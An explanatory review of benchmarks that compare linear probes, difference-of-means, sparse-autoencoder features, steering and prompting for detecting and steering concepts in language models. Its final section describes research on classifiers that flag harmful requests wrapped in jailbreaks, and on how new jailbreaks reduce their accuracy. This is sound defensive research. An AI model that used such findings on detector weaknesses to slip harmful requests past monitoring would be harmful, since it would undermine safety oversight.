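# Benchmarks that compare probes, sparse-autoencoder features, steering and prompting in language models

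## What are these methods, and how can they be put on one scale?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each layer of the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers have developed many methods for reading activations, to find out whether a text has some property, and for changing them, to alter what the model writes. They often tested a new method in their own way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) criticise this habit in *MIB* because it leaves unclear whether the method improves on earlier ones. Benchmark suites that compare the methods have appeared since 2024. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best known, and it also covers prompting, the obvious alternative of asking the model for what one wants.

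### Activations, directions and two jobs

Nearly all the suites take their activations from the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this is the running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym* that information from the input must be somewhere in the stream at every layer to reach the output, so the stream is a sensible place to look for a concept. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, each token's vector in the stream has 4,096 entries.

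A concept here is a property that a text may express, specified in a benchmark by a short description such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". Single entries of an activation vector rarely match concepts one to one, so most of the methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, or more generally to a linear subspace.

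If a concept has a direction in a model's activations, that direction can be used to detect the concept or to steer the model. Detection scores how strongly a text expresses the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along the direction. Steering pushes activations along the direction while the model generates, to see whether the concept turns up in the text. Detection requires only that the direction and the concept go together in the data, whereas steering requires that the direction affect what the model does, so a direction that is good for one may be poor for the other. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) lists this "predict/control discrepancy" among the reasons why researchers have seldom tested systematically whether interpretability methods can control a model's output.

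The hypothesis has exceptions. A single direction often suffices for a yes-or-no concept such as refusing a request. But Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MAxBench* that "animals" or "countries" have many members and may need a richer shape, and that the days of the week tend to lie on a circle. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes another exception, in which the activations encode a concept nonlinearly and steering along the difference between two averages fails.

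### The families of methods

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation. Its score is the dot product h · w, which is the sum of each entry of the activation h times the matching weight in w. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels. Training requires labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. One can also steer with the probe by replacing h with h + αw, where α is the steering strength.

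Difference-of-means requires the same examples and no training at all. It takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. The result serves as w for both jobs. AxBench calls this method DiffMean and includes several relatives that also produce one direction per concept:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most, and linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies the same procedure to differences between randomly paired activations.
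- A supervised steering vector (SSV) is a vector that training adjusts until adding it makes the positive responses more probable.
- ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced along with the benchmark, learns a single direction for both jobs at once. During training the direction's own detection scores set how strongly it steers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from no concept. It is a wide, shallow network that researchers train on activations from general text, so that it rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes one number per dictionary entry,

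z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc),

where σ sets low values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec.

Training minimises the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on activity in z, which makes z sparse. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the activation is (3,4). This activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Using the third direction incurs a smaller penalty because only one entry is active. Adding such specialised entries makes the dictionary larger, and the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, have from about 16,000 to a million entries.

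Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, with encoder weights that detect it and a decoder direction that can steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". In the usual labelling procedure, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use for scoring in *SAEBench*, a language model reads texts that activate a feature of the trained SAE and writes a description of it. The model then predicts from the description alone which other texts activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. In *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, a user describes a concept, searches the stored feature descriptions, chooses the best match and takes its column of the decoder matrix as the steering vector. The user can add this vector to the activation, as in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen instead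 clamp the feature by setting it to a chosen value, decoding, and adding back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If someone has already trained and labelled the dictionary, the user only has to supply a description.

Prompting requires only a description of the concept, with no access to the model's activations. For steering, AxBench uses a second language model to turn the description into an instruction, which goes before the user's request. In Jørgensen and Hansen's example, the instruction is to bring baseball into all responses, and the request is "Write a poem." For detection, a language model rates the concept's presence in the text from 0 to 2.

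Finetuning trains the model further on responses that express the concept. Full supervised finetuning updates all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Positive examples are enough, and Wu and colleagues discard the negative ones. They also count LoReFT as finetuning, although it trains a low-rank edit of the activations and does not change the weights. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classes the same method as activation steering. A claim that steering performs worse than finetuning therefore depends a little on how a suite classifies methods like LoReFT.

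### A worked example in two dimensions

For example, if each activation had only two numbers, two texts with the concept might have activations (3,1) and (5,1), and two texts without it might have (1,0) and (1,2). The average is (4,1) with the concept and (1,1) without it, so the difference-of-means is (3,0). The second entry is zero because its average is the same in both groups.

A new activation, (2,5), has a score of 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6. Its large second entry has no effect because it is multiplied by 0. The two positives score 9 and 15 and the negatives score 3 each, so the new text falls between the groups, closer to the average negative (3) than to the average positive (12).

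To steer, we first scale the direction to length one, which gives (1,0). Adding it with strength 3 turns (2,5) into (5,5) and raises the score from 6 to 15, the same as the strongest positive example. Strength 30 would give (32,5), a vector unlike any the model produced on these texts, and the later layers might produce nonsense from it. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that edited activations can fall outside the model's normal range, and every suite that compares steering methods needs a way to choose the strength.

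A linear probe trained on these four points would also find the horizontal direction. The two methods can give different directions when the entries vary together. Suppose a concept adds only to the first entry, while something unrelated, such as the formality of the text, adds equally to both. The best detector is then (1,−1), which cancels the formality by subtracting the second entry from the first. The difference-of-means still points along (1,0) if formal and informal texts are equally common in both groups. Steering with the detector's direction would push the second entry down, which the concept never does. Jørgensen and Hansen draw the same distinction inside an SAE, where they regard the encoder as the detector and the decoder as the better guide to what the feature represents.

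### One scale for detection

Different methods produce scores on different scales. A probe gives a probability, a difference-of-means score can be any number, a sparse-autoencoder feature gives exactly zero on many texts, and a language model used as a rater gives 0, 1 or 2. The usual way to compare them is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) define it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* as the likelihood that a classifier scores a positive example above a negative one.

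AUROC is the fraction of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, there are four pairs. The 0.9 is higher than both negatives, and the 0.4 is higher than only the 0.1, so the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

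AUROC involves no threshold, so it can overstate how well a detector works once a user has to set one. Suppose the activation (2,5) from the example came from a text that does express the concept. Its score of 6 is still higher than both negatives' scores, so the AUROC over all five texts is 1. But a user who set the threshold at 7.5, halfway between the two group averages, would miss that text.

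Steering has no equally natural measure, since its outcome is text. AxBench uses an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. Other benchmarks use only tasks where a successful intervention changes the next word in a predictable way.

### Unequal supervision

Even on a common measure, the comparison is uneven, because a difference-of-means direction is computed from examples of the concept being tested (144 per concept in AxBench), while the SAE is trained before anyone chooses the concept. The SAE can do well only if one of its features matches the concept and that feature can be found from its machine-written label.

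AxBench partly makes up for this by drawing its concepts from lists of SAE labels, so every concept has a feature with a matching label. But if a label is wrong, the SAE gets a low score for a concept that its feature never represented, and the score reflects the labelling as much as the dictionary.

Another remedy is to let the SAE benefit from labelled examples too. The suites do this to very different degrees, so "SAE" in a table of results can mean any of the following methods. AxBench's variant SAE-A uses the examples to pick the feature with the highest AUROC, without changing it. Mueller and colleagues use supervision to learn a mask that selects a set of features. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the features whose average values differ most between positives and negatives, up to 128 in their main experiments, and then train a probe on them, so the labels also determine each feature's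 weight.

Even a table's "supervision" column needs careful reading. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists "None" for its SAE, which describes how the dictionary was trained, but a classifier trained on labels selects the SAE's features. The strongest supervision in *RAVEL* is "counterfactual": examples that state what the model should output once part of its activation is replaced with the corresponding part from another prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction or subspace from such examples, so it is trained on the same operation that the benchmark scores. Appapogu and colleagues are more explicit, listing separately whether each method uses labels, what data it learns from and whether it requires negative examples. They also note that labels serve only to select the SAE's features. Methods can also differ in the data they use, which *RepBench* (2026) addresses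 by compiling public benchmarks into shared examples for probes and steering methods.

Prompting uses no examples of the concept, but Jørgensen and Hansen remark that comparing it with the other methods can seem unfair, because the model's developers trained it specifically to follow instructions.

How much these differences matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who already knows which concept to detect can have a language model write the examples, which Wu and colleagues estimate costs less than $0.00006 each, or less than a cent for 144. For that user, the SAE's lack of supervision is only a disadvantage. Someone who wants to find out which concepts a model represents cannot write examples in advance, so a supervised method has nothing to train on. Most of the suites test the case where the concept is already known.

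### The suites

The table lists the main suites by date. The 2026 suites focus more on side effects, such as lost fluency or lower accuracy on other tasks, and on whether steering still works when conditions change, which is the subject of *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026). Yang and colleagues, whose own suite is SteerScope, also describe three narrower suites: SteeringSafety for safety-related behaviour, CLaS-Bench for control across 32 languages, and SteerEval for concepts at different levels of detail.

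| Suite | Date | Methods compared | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (Huang and colleagues) | February 2024 | PCA, SAE features, probes, masks over neurons, DAS | Whether an edit changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others intact |
| CausalGym (Arora and colleagues) | February 2024 | Probes, difference-of-means, DAS, PCA, other single directions | How far an edit along one direction shifts the predicted next word |
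| Bhalla and colleagues | November 2024 | SAE features, probes, steering vectors, prompting, two "lenses" that translate activations into vocabulary words | Whether the intended topic appears, and how coherent the text remains |
| AxBench (Wu and colleagues) | January 2025 | Probes, difference-of-means and relatives, SAE features, prompting, finetuning | Concept detection and steering |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Classifiers on raw activations and on SAE features | AUROC on 113 classification datasets |
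| SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) | 2025 | SAEs of seven designs, mainly with one another | Eight metrics of detection, interpretability, reconstruction and separation of concepts |
| MIB (Mueller and colleagues) | April 2025 | DAS, and masks over neurons, principal components or SAE features; a separate track for circuits | Whether edits have the effect that a causal model of the task predicts |
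| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | March 2026 | Several steering methods | Control, preserved capabilities and robustness under stress |
| *RepBench* | July 2026 | Difference-of-means, PCA, probes and others | Whether a concept's readout transfers to new datasets |
| MAxBench (Appapogu and colleagues) | September 2026 | Ten ways of locating a concept, and prompting | Whether a representation covers all of a many-membered concept and nothing else |
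| SteerScope (Yang and colleagues) | October 2026 | 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning | 15 metrics of steering effect, side effects, generalisation and dependence on data |

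## Which method best detects a concept on AxBench?

Difference-of-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 detect concepts best on AxBench, with mean AUROCs of 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of them. All three learn a direction from labelled examples of the concept. The SAE feature whose label supplied the concept has a mean AUROC of 0.695. A method that learns from labelled examples can use any difference between the positive and negative examples, even one unrelated to the concept, so the meaning of these scores depends on where the examples came from.

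### The examples

AxBench takes activations from two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models. Each of the four model-layer combinations is a separate task with its own 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues sampled from the feature labels of the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. One label is "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts".

Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples. An example consists of an instruction and a response. Language models wrote all the responses, in four steps:

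1. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics.
2. For the positives, Wu and colleagues draw instructions of that genre from a pool, and GPT-4o-mini writes responses that work the concept in.
3. For the ordinary negatives, they draw instructions from all three genres, and the Gemma model under study answers them in its usual way. The concepts share these negatives, which keeps the cost down.
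4. For the hard negatives, which appear only in the test set, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with several senses, and writes responses that use such a word in an unrelated sense.

For the concept "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge", for example, a hard negative might be a response about the card game bridge, since "bridge" is a related word with several senses. A detector that reacts to the word alone would give this response a high score and rank it above a response that does contain the concept, which would lower the detector's AUROC.

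Few of the test examples are hard negatives. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, reuse ten AxBench concepts, each with 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and 2 to 8 hard negatives, for a total of 768 examples. Only 48 of these are hard negatives, about 12% of all the negatives. If the other concepts have a similar mix, a detector could separate the positives perfectly from the ordinary negatives, do no better than chance on the hard ones, and still have an AUROC of about 0.94 (0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.5), the same as the best methods on AxBench.

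### From token scores to a text score

A direction w gives one score per token, h · w, while the labels apply to whole texts. Someone has to decide how to pool the token scores into one number. In their description of the method, Wu and colleagues take the maximum,

score(text) = max over tokens i of (hᵢ · w),

and then rescale the scores for each concept to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves their order and so the AUROC unchanged.

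Scoring a response by its maximum token score instead of its average can reverse a ranking. For example, a 100-token response might name the Golden Gate Bridge once, so that one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, while every token scores 1 in a second response that never mentions the bridge. The first response has the higher maximum (10 against 1) but the lower average (0.1 against 1). Taking the maximum therefore suits concepts that appear in a few words, as well as SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. It probably suits a diffuse property such as a formal tone less well, because one stray token can decide the score.

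Wu and colleagues mention averaging instead of the maximum when they describe their results, but the published scores very likely use the maximum. They also use it to select the features for SAE-A, and Balasubramanian and Feizi score the SAE by its maximum when they reuse the benchmark's data.

### The scores

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, the benchmark's official results page, lists the AUROC of twelve methods on each task. Labels such as "2B L10" give the model size and layer, in this case layer 10 of the smaller model.

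| Method | Mean | 2B L10 | 2B L20 | 9B L20 | 9B L31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
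| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
| Input × gradient | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

The top methods tie on mean score, but results differ widely between layers. ReFT-r1 is first on three of the four tasks but falls to 0.869 on the last, behind bag-of-words, a classifier that uses only word counts. The linear probe is the most consistent method, with scores between 0.933 and 0.946. That is some reason to prefer it for a new layer when detectors can't be tested first, although its mean is no better than the others'.

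Prompting and bag-of-words use the text and not the activations. Their scores still vary between columns because each task has its own concepts and texts. Bag-of-words scores 0.909 on one layer of the smaller model and 0.931 on the other. A difference of about 0.02 between two columns may therefore come from the concepts alone, so it is weak evidence about which layer is better for detecting them.

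Wu and colleagues write in the lay summary of the conference version that for detection "simple statistical checks inside the model outperform everything else". On average they do, but their lead over prompting is only 0.013, and on layer 31 of the larger model prompting comes first by 0.001. The disadvantage of prompting is the computation it requires at scale, since a language model has to read every text again for each concept, whereas using a direction takes only one dot product per token once the activations have been computed.

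The last two methods, integrated gradients and input × gradient, use gradients to attribute a trained classifier's output to individual activations. Both have a mean below 0.5, so they tend to give higher scores to texts without the concept. Reversing the sign of the input × gradient scores would turn 0.246 into 0.754, which is better than the SAE. The low score is therefore due more to the wrong sign than to a lack of information, although knowing to reverse the sign would require labelled data.

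Nobody has added a method to the detection table since the original paper, though Stanford NLP invites entries. The steering table on the same page has gained four. Perhaps researchers saw little room for improvement in detection, where the best methods already order about 94% of the pairs correctly.

### Rare concepts

Half of the examples in the main test express the concept. Most concepts are much rarer in ordinary text, where a detector that does well on balanced data may produce mostly false alarms. AUROC does not reflect this, because adding more negatives of the same kind does not change the fraction of positive-negative pairs that are ordered correctly.

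Unlike AUROC, F1 changes with the ratio of negatives to positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of positives that the detector finds). For example, a detector might find 32 of 36 positives and raise a false alarm on one in 20 negatives. With 36 negatives, it raises about 2 false alarms, and its F1 is 0.91. With 3,636 negatives, it raises about 182, and its F1 drops to 0.26, although the detector and its AUROC are the same.

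*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives another reason to look beyond AUROC. It applies two sanity checks to 18 metrics, testing whether each is sensitive to missing or excess concept labels. Only five metrics pass, including F1, and AUROC fails. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 texts express a concept and a perfect detector ranks those 100 first. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers the AUROC only from 1 to about 0.997. F1, with the threshold set to select those 100 texts, falls from 1 to 0.67 because half of the detections now count as false positives. On a balanced set like AxBench's main test, removing half of the labels would lower the AUROC to about 0.83, so the weakness matters mostly for rare concepts.

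Wu and colleagues ran a second test for this situation, with 100 extra negatives for every positive, so that about 1% of the texts express the concept. They set each method's threshold to maximize its F1. The methods rank in much the same order as on balanced data. The SAE again does poorly, which is a little surprising, because a feature that is zero on most texts ought to raise few false alarms. The scores of LAT and PCA fall considerably.

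The imbalanced test makes the concepts rarer but no harder to tell apart. The added texts are ordinary negatives, so the few hard negatives become an even smaller share of the total. Someone searching a large collection for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge will also find many texts about other bridges, and the test gives little evidence of how well a detector handles them.

### Letting the labels choose the SAE feature

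SAE-A has a mean of 0.917, against 0.695 for the SAE with its labelled feature. Both use the same trained dictionary, so the whole gain comes from using labelled examples to choose the feature. This gain closes about nine-tenths of the gap to difference-of-means. The 0.917 is a fair estimate for new texts of the same kind, because the luck involved in picking the best of thousands of features on 144 examples does not carry over to the test examples.

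The labelled feature scores about 0.75 on the smaller Gemma model and 0.65 on the larger, while SAE-A scores about 0.92 on both. The larger model's dictionaries therefore also contain good detectors, but the written label leads to the wrong feature more often, either because it describes its feature badly or because several features share the concept.

The 0.917 score is the more informative one for judging whether SAEs learn directions that correspond to concepts. It matters little for choosing a detector, because anyone with the 144 examples that SAE-A needs can average activations instead and get a slightly better result without an SAE.

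### Words, genres and authors

Bag-of-words has a mean of 0.914, almost the same as SAE-A. It orders about 9 in 100 pairs wrongly, compared with about 6 for difference-of-means and about 30 for the SAE's labelled feature. Difference-of-means, which reads the model's activations, therefore makes about a third fewer mistakes than bag-of-words.

One explanation is that the concepts are largely about words. Many SAE labels begin with "references to" or "mentions of", and a text that mentions JSON objects will usually contain the word "JSON". GPT-4o-mini may strengthen the effect, since a model told to include a concept is likely to use the most obvious words for it. The hard negatives are intended to prevent this shortcut, but they are few, and their other words often show that a different sense is meant. A response about the card game contains "bridge" but probably also "cards", "partner" and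 "trump".

The instructions provide a second cue, because those for the positives match the concept's genre, while those for the ordinary negatives come from all three genres. For a programming concept, all the positives answer programming questions, but many of the negatives do not. A detector that had learned only to recognise code would therefore do quite well on the JSON concept.

Authorship may be a third cue. In both the training and test data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives and a Gemma model wrote all the ordinary negatives. The two models' texts probably differ in length, layout and common phrases. Difference-of-means averages over all the tokens in each group, so its direction will contain some of that difference along with the concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so a detector that recognised only the author could not tell them from the positives. It would separate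 the ordinary negatives perfectly, perform at chance on the hard ones and have an AUROC of about 0.94, which matches the earlier calculation. This is an inference from how Wu and colleagues built the data, not a published finding. Using the positives of other concepts as negatives would test it, because the same model would then have written both groups.

There is also evidence that the labelled methods do not rely only on such cues. Prompting sees no training examples, so it cannot learn who wrote the positive examples, yet its mean is 0.929. The concepts must therefore be clear in most of the texts.

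Every method that learns from the labels can exploit the cues, but prompting and the SAE's labelled feature cannot. SAE-A does learn from the labels, so the feature it selects might respond partly to genre or style. Difference-of-means leads prompting by 0.013, which a slight advantage from authorship could explain. It leads the labelled SAE feature by 0.247, but prompting leads that feature by nearly as much without access to the cues, so the labelled feature's poor result does not depend on them.

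### HARP and ten of the concepts

Balasubramanian and Feizi provide a partial check, though their aim was to test whether methods that require compute-intensive training, such as SAEs, reveal more than looking up similar activations does. Their system, HARP, is a GPT-4o-mini agent with a database of 26 million activations, each stored with its surrounding text, and a few tools for averaging and subtracting vectors.

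HARP detects concepts without using the database. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are meant to differ only in the concept, computes a difference-of-means direction from them, and scores a text by its highest-scoring token. Because the agent writes both sentences in each pair, the direction cannot reflect differences in authorship, or in genre if the pairs are as well matched as intended.

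The test uses ten concepts from layer 31 of the larger Gemma model. Balasubramanian and Feizi compare HARP with the labelled SAE feature and with an activation oracle, a language model that others had finetuned to answer questions about activations.

| Method | AUROC, all negatives | AUROC, hard negatives only |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| SAE (labelled feature) | 0.704 | 0.693 |

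HARP's score of 0.856 on hard negatives is the best available evidence that a difference-of-means direction can detect the concept itself, since neither the author nor an obvious word distinguishes these texts from the positives. Its score of 0.892 on all negatives is lower than the 0.921 that difference-of-means gets at this layer with AxBench's own training examples. Authorship and genre might explain the gap, but it could just as easily come from the smaller number of examples or the choice of ten concepts out of 500.

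HARP's lead over the oracle is less certain. Judging from the two columns, HARP and the oracle are almost equal on ordinary negatives, at about 0.90 and 0.89, so nearly all of the difference comes from the 48 hard ones. For a concept with two hard negatives, moving one of them from below all the positives to above them lowers that concept's AUROC by 0.5 and the mean over ten concepts by 0.05, which is half of HARP's lead. Balasubramanian and Feizi give no error bars because, they say, these would be much smaller than the effects, but that is hard to accept for so few hard negatives. The oracle also receives the average activation over the whole response, while HARP and the SAE use the highest-scoring token, so averaging may weaken the signal from a brief concept too much for the oracle to detect it.

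The SAE's result repeats AxBench's finding, using data from AxBench. At the same layer, over all 500 concepts, the feature that defines the concept (SAE) has an AUROC of 0.659, while the feature selected using labels (SAE-A) has 0.907. This difference suggests that Balasubramanian and Feizi's setting is not ideal for the SAE, although they regard it as ideal because they score the SAE with the defining feature. They include neither SAE-A nor a probe trained on AxBench's examples, so their results cannot show whether HARP improves on the methods at the top of the AxBench table.

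They also tested the case in which nobody has named the concept, where an SAE should be most useful. They used each method to list a passage's five main concepts from its average activation. The passages came from summaries of bills in the US Congress and from Wikipedia, and a language model judged the lists against the passages and against human annotations. HARP covered 1.9 times as much of the content as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. The comparison is somewhat uneven because an SAE is trained on the activations of single tokens, and the average over a passage may not resemble any of them. HARP's database also held very few legal documents at first, and HARP did well on the bills only after Balasubramanian and Feizi added some. They count this as an advantage of retrieval, since an SAE or an oracle would need retraining to cover a new subject, but it also means that HARP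 had extra help on the bills and the other two methods did not.

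## Do SAE features make a better classifier than raw activations?

On average, SAE features do not make a better classifier. Given the same labelled examples, a classifier trained on raw activations usually does at least as well as one trained on SAE features. Most of the exceptions come from studies that combine information from all the tokens of a text, and their results depend heavily on which baseline the SAE features are compared with.

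Most of these classifiers use the labels to weight many features, whereas AxBench's SAE-A picks a single feature. There was good reason to expect this to work. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so with 50 examples a linear probe can fit the labels in many ways, some of which rely on chance patterns in the sample. If a handful of SAE features capture the concept, a classifier restricted to those features has fewer ways to fit chance patterns.

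### How a k-sparse probe works

*A is for Absorption* (2024) defines a k-sparse probe as a linear probe trained on only k neurons or SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues build theirs in four steps:

1. They run the model on the training texts and pass each text's last-token activation through the SAE encoder, which gives one value per feature.
2. For each feature j, they compute the gap between its average value on the positives and on the negatives, dⱼ = |mean₊(zⱼ) − mean₋(zⱼ)|.
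3. They keep the k features with the largest gaps and discard the rest.
4. They fit a logistic regression to the k remaining values, with an L1 penalty, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

Suppose the task is to recognise texts that mention a living room. A feature for rooms averages 4.0 on the positives and 0.5 on the negatives, one for furniture averages 1.5 and 0.3, one for numbers 0.2 and 1.0, and one for full stops 2.0 and 2.1. The absolute differences between these averages are 3.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1. With k = 2, the probe uses the features for rooms and furniture. With k = 3, it also uses the one for numbers, probably with a negative weight, since that feature is more active on the negatives.

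Ranking by the gap in averages favours features that take large values. *A is for Absorption* instead trains an L1-penalised regression on all the features and keeps the k with the largest weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks by the mutual information between the class and whether a feature is active, so the size of the feature's value does not affect the ranking.

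### 113 datasets and a toolkit of baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues collected datasets for tasks such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a place is in Manhattan. Unlike AxBench's concepts, these tasks do not come from SAE labels, and there may be no single feature for "front page". This makes the test harder for the SAE and closer to the situation of someone who brings their own task.

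The main experiments use layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with k set to 16 or 128 and dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features. Dictionary size had little effect. Probes did better with a larger k and with dictionaries that keep more features active per token, which slightly weakens the case for a method whose appeal is that it needs only a few features.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Logistic regression without PCA performed best most often.

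They then tested whether adding SAE probes helps a practitioner who already has these five baselines, using what they call the "quiver of arrows" test. For each dataset, they chose the classifier with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training) and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores was their measure of how much the SAE probes helped.

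Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.93 and 0.88. Someone who chooses between them by validation score will pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data. Adding a method that wins on some datasets can therefore lower the average test score if those datasets can't be identified from the validation data.

Choosing the best SAE probe by its test score tends to overstate how well it performs. If ten SAE probes all had a true AUROC of 0.90 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.02, the best of the ten would score about 0.93 by luck alone. Kantamneni and Engels describe a similar mistake in a companion post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They had seen SAE probes win on very noisy datasets when they took the highest test scores. When they used validation data to choose instead, they could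 not reliably tell when the SAE probe was the better choice.

| Condition | What varies | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Toolkit | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUROC falls slightly |
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Toolkit | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
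| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain, though many wins on single datasets |
| Shifted test data | Translated, altered or harder texts, for 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions don't use the toolkit because validation data would be a poor basis for choosing from it. With noisy labels, the validation data contain the same errors as the training data, and with shifted texts, they don't resemble the test data.

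Two features of the toolkit test count against the SAE. The test includes several SAE probes at once, which gives more chances for one of them to look good on validation data by luck. Ties, which are common with few training examples, also go to the SAE probe. The negative result does not depend on these choices, however. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline by test score, and the SAE probe was behind on average in every condition. They found no average gain on Llama 3.1 8B either, where they repeated all the conditions except the shifted test data.

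In one of the shifted tasks, a feature labelled as mentions of living rooms detects the English phrase with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUROC drops to 0.64 because the feature is not active on the French phrase at all. The feature detects something narrower than the concept, which English training data alone would not reveal.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the probes were instead relying on irrelevant features. They had a language model rank eight features per task by how relevant their descriptions looked, then dropped the less relevant ones. This helped on two of the three tasks they tried, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the loss from the shift. In the living-room task, the feature ranked last, described as being about laboratory equipment, did best of the eight on the French texts, with an AUROC of 0.65. Either its description is wrong or the test contains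 an unintended cue. Either way, the descriptions were a poor guide to which features would transfer.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar test on a single task that matters for safety. The classifier has to recognise when a user wants something harmful, even if the request contains a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's refusals.

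The training data combine harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from the Alpaca instruction dataset. Smith and colleagues attached four jailbreaks to harmful requests. They also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words a text contains. The out-of-distribution set uses different source datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent framings, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. There are 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

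A linear probe on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B has an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted set of new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature does not fit the training data well. K-sparse probes with about 20 features do fit it, and they nearly match the linear probe on new examples of the same kind, but their performance drops more than the linear probe's on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had predicted that it would drop less. Choosing the features by differences in mean activation or by L1 weights gave similar results, so the ranking method is unlikely to be the cause.

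They suspected that the public dictionaries, trained without the model's own chat responses, lacked the right features. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed about half the gap. They also removed the limit on the number of features by training an ordinary linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. With the original dictionary, this probe scored only 0.002 lower than the one trained on raw activations on new examples of a familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. If these differences are in AUROC, the probe on raw activations misordered fewer than one pair in 1,000 on the shifted set, while the probe on x̂ misordered about 50. So the loss does not come only from keeping too few features, because the reconstruction also lacks some of the information the linear probe uses to detect unfamiliar jailbreaks.

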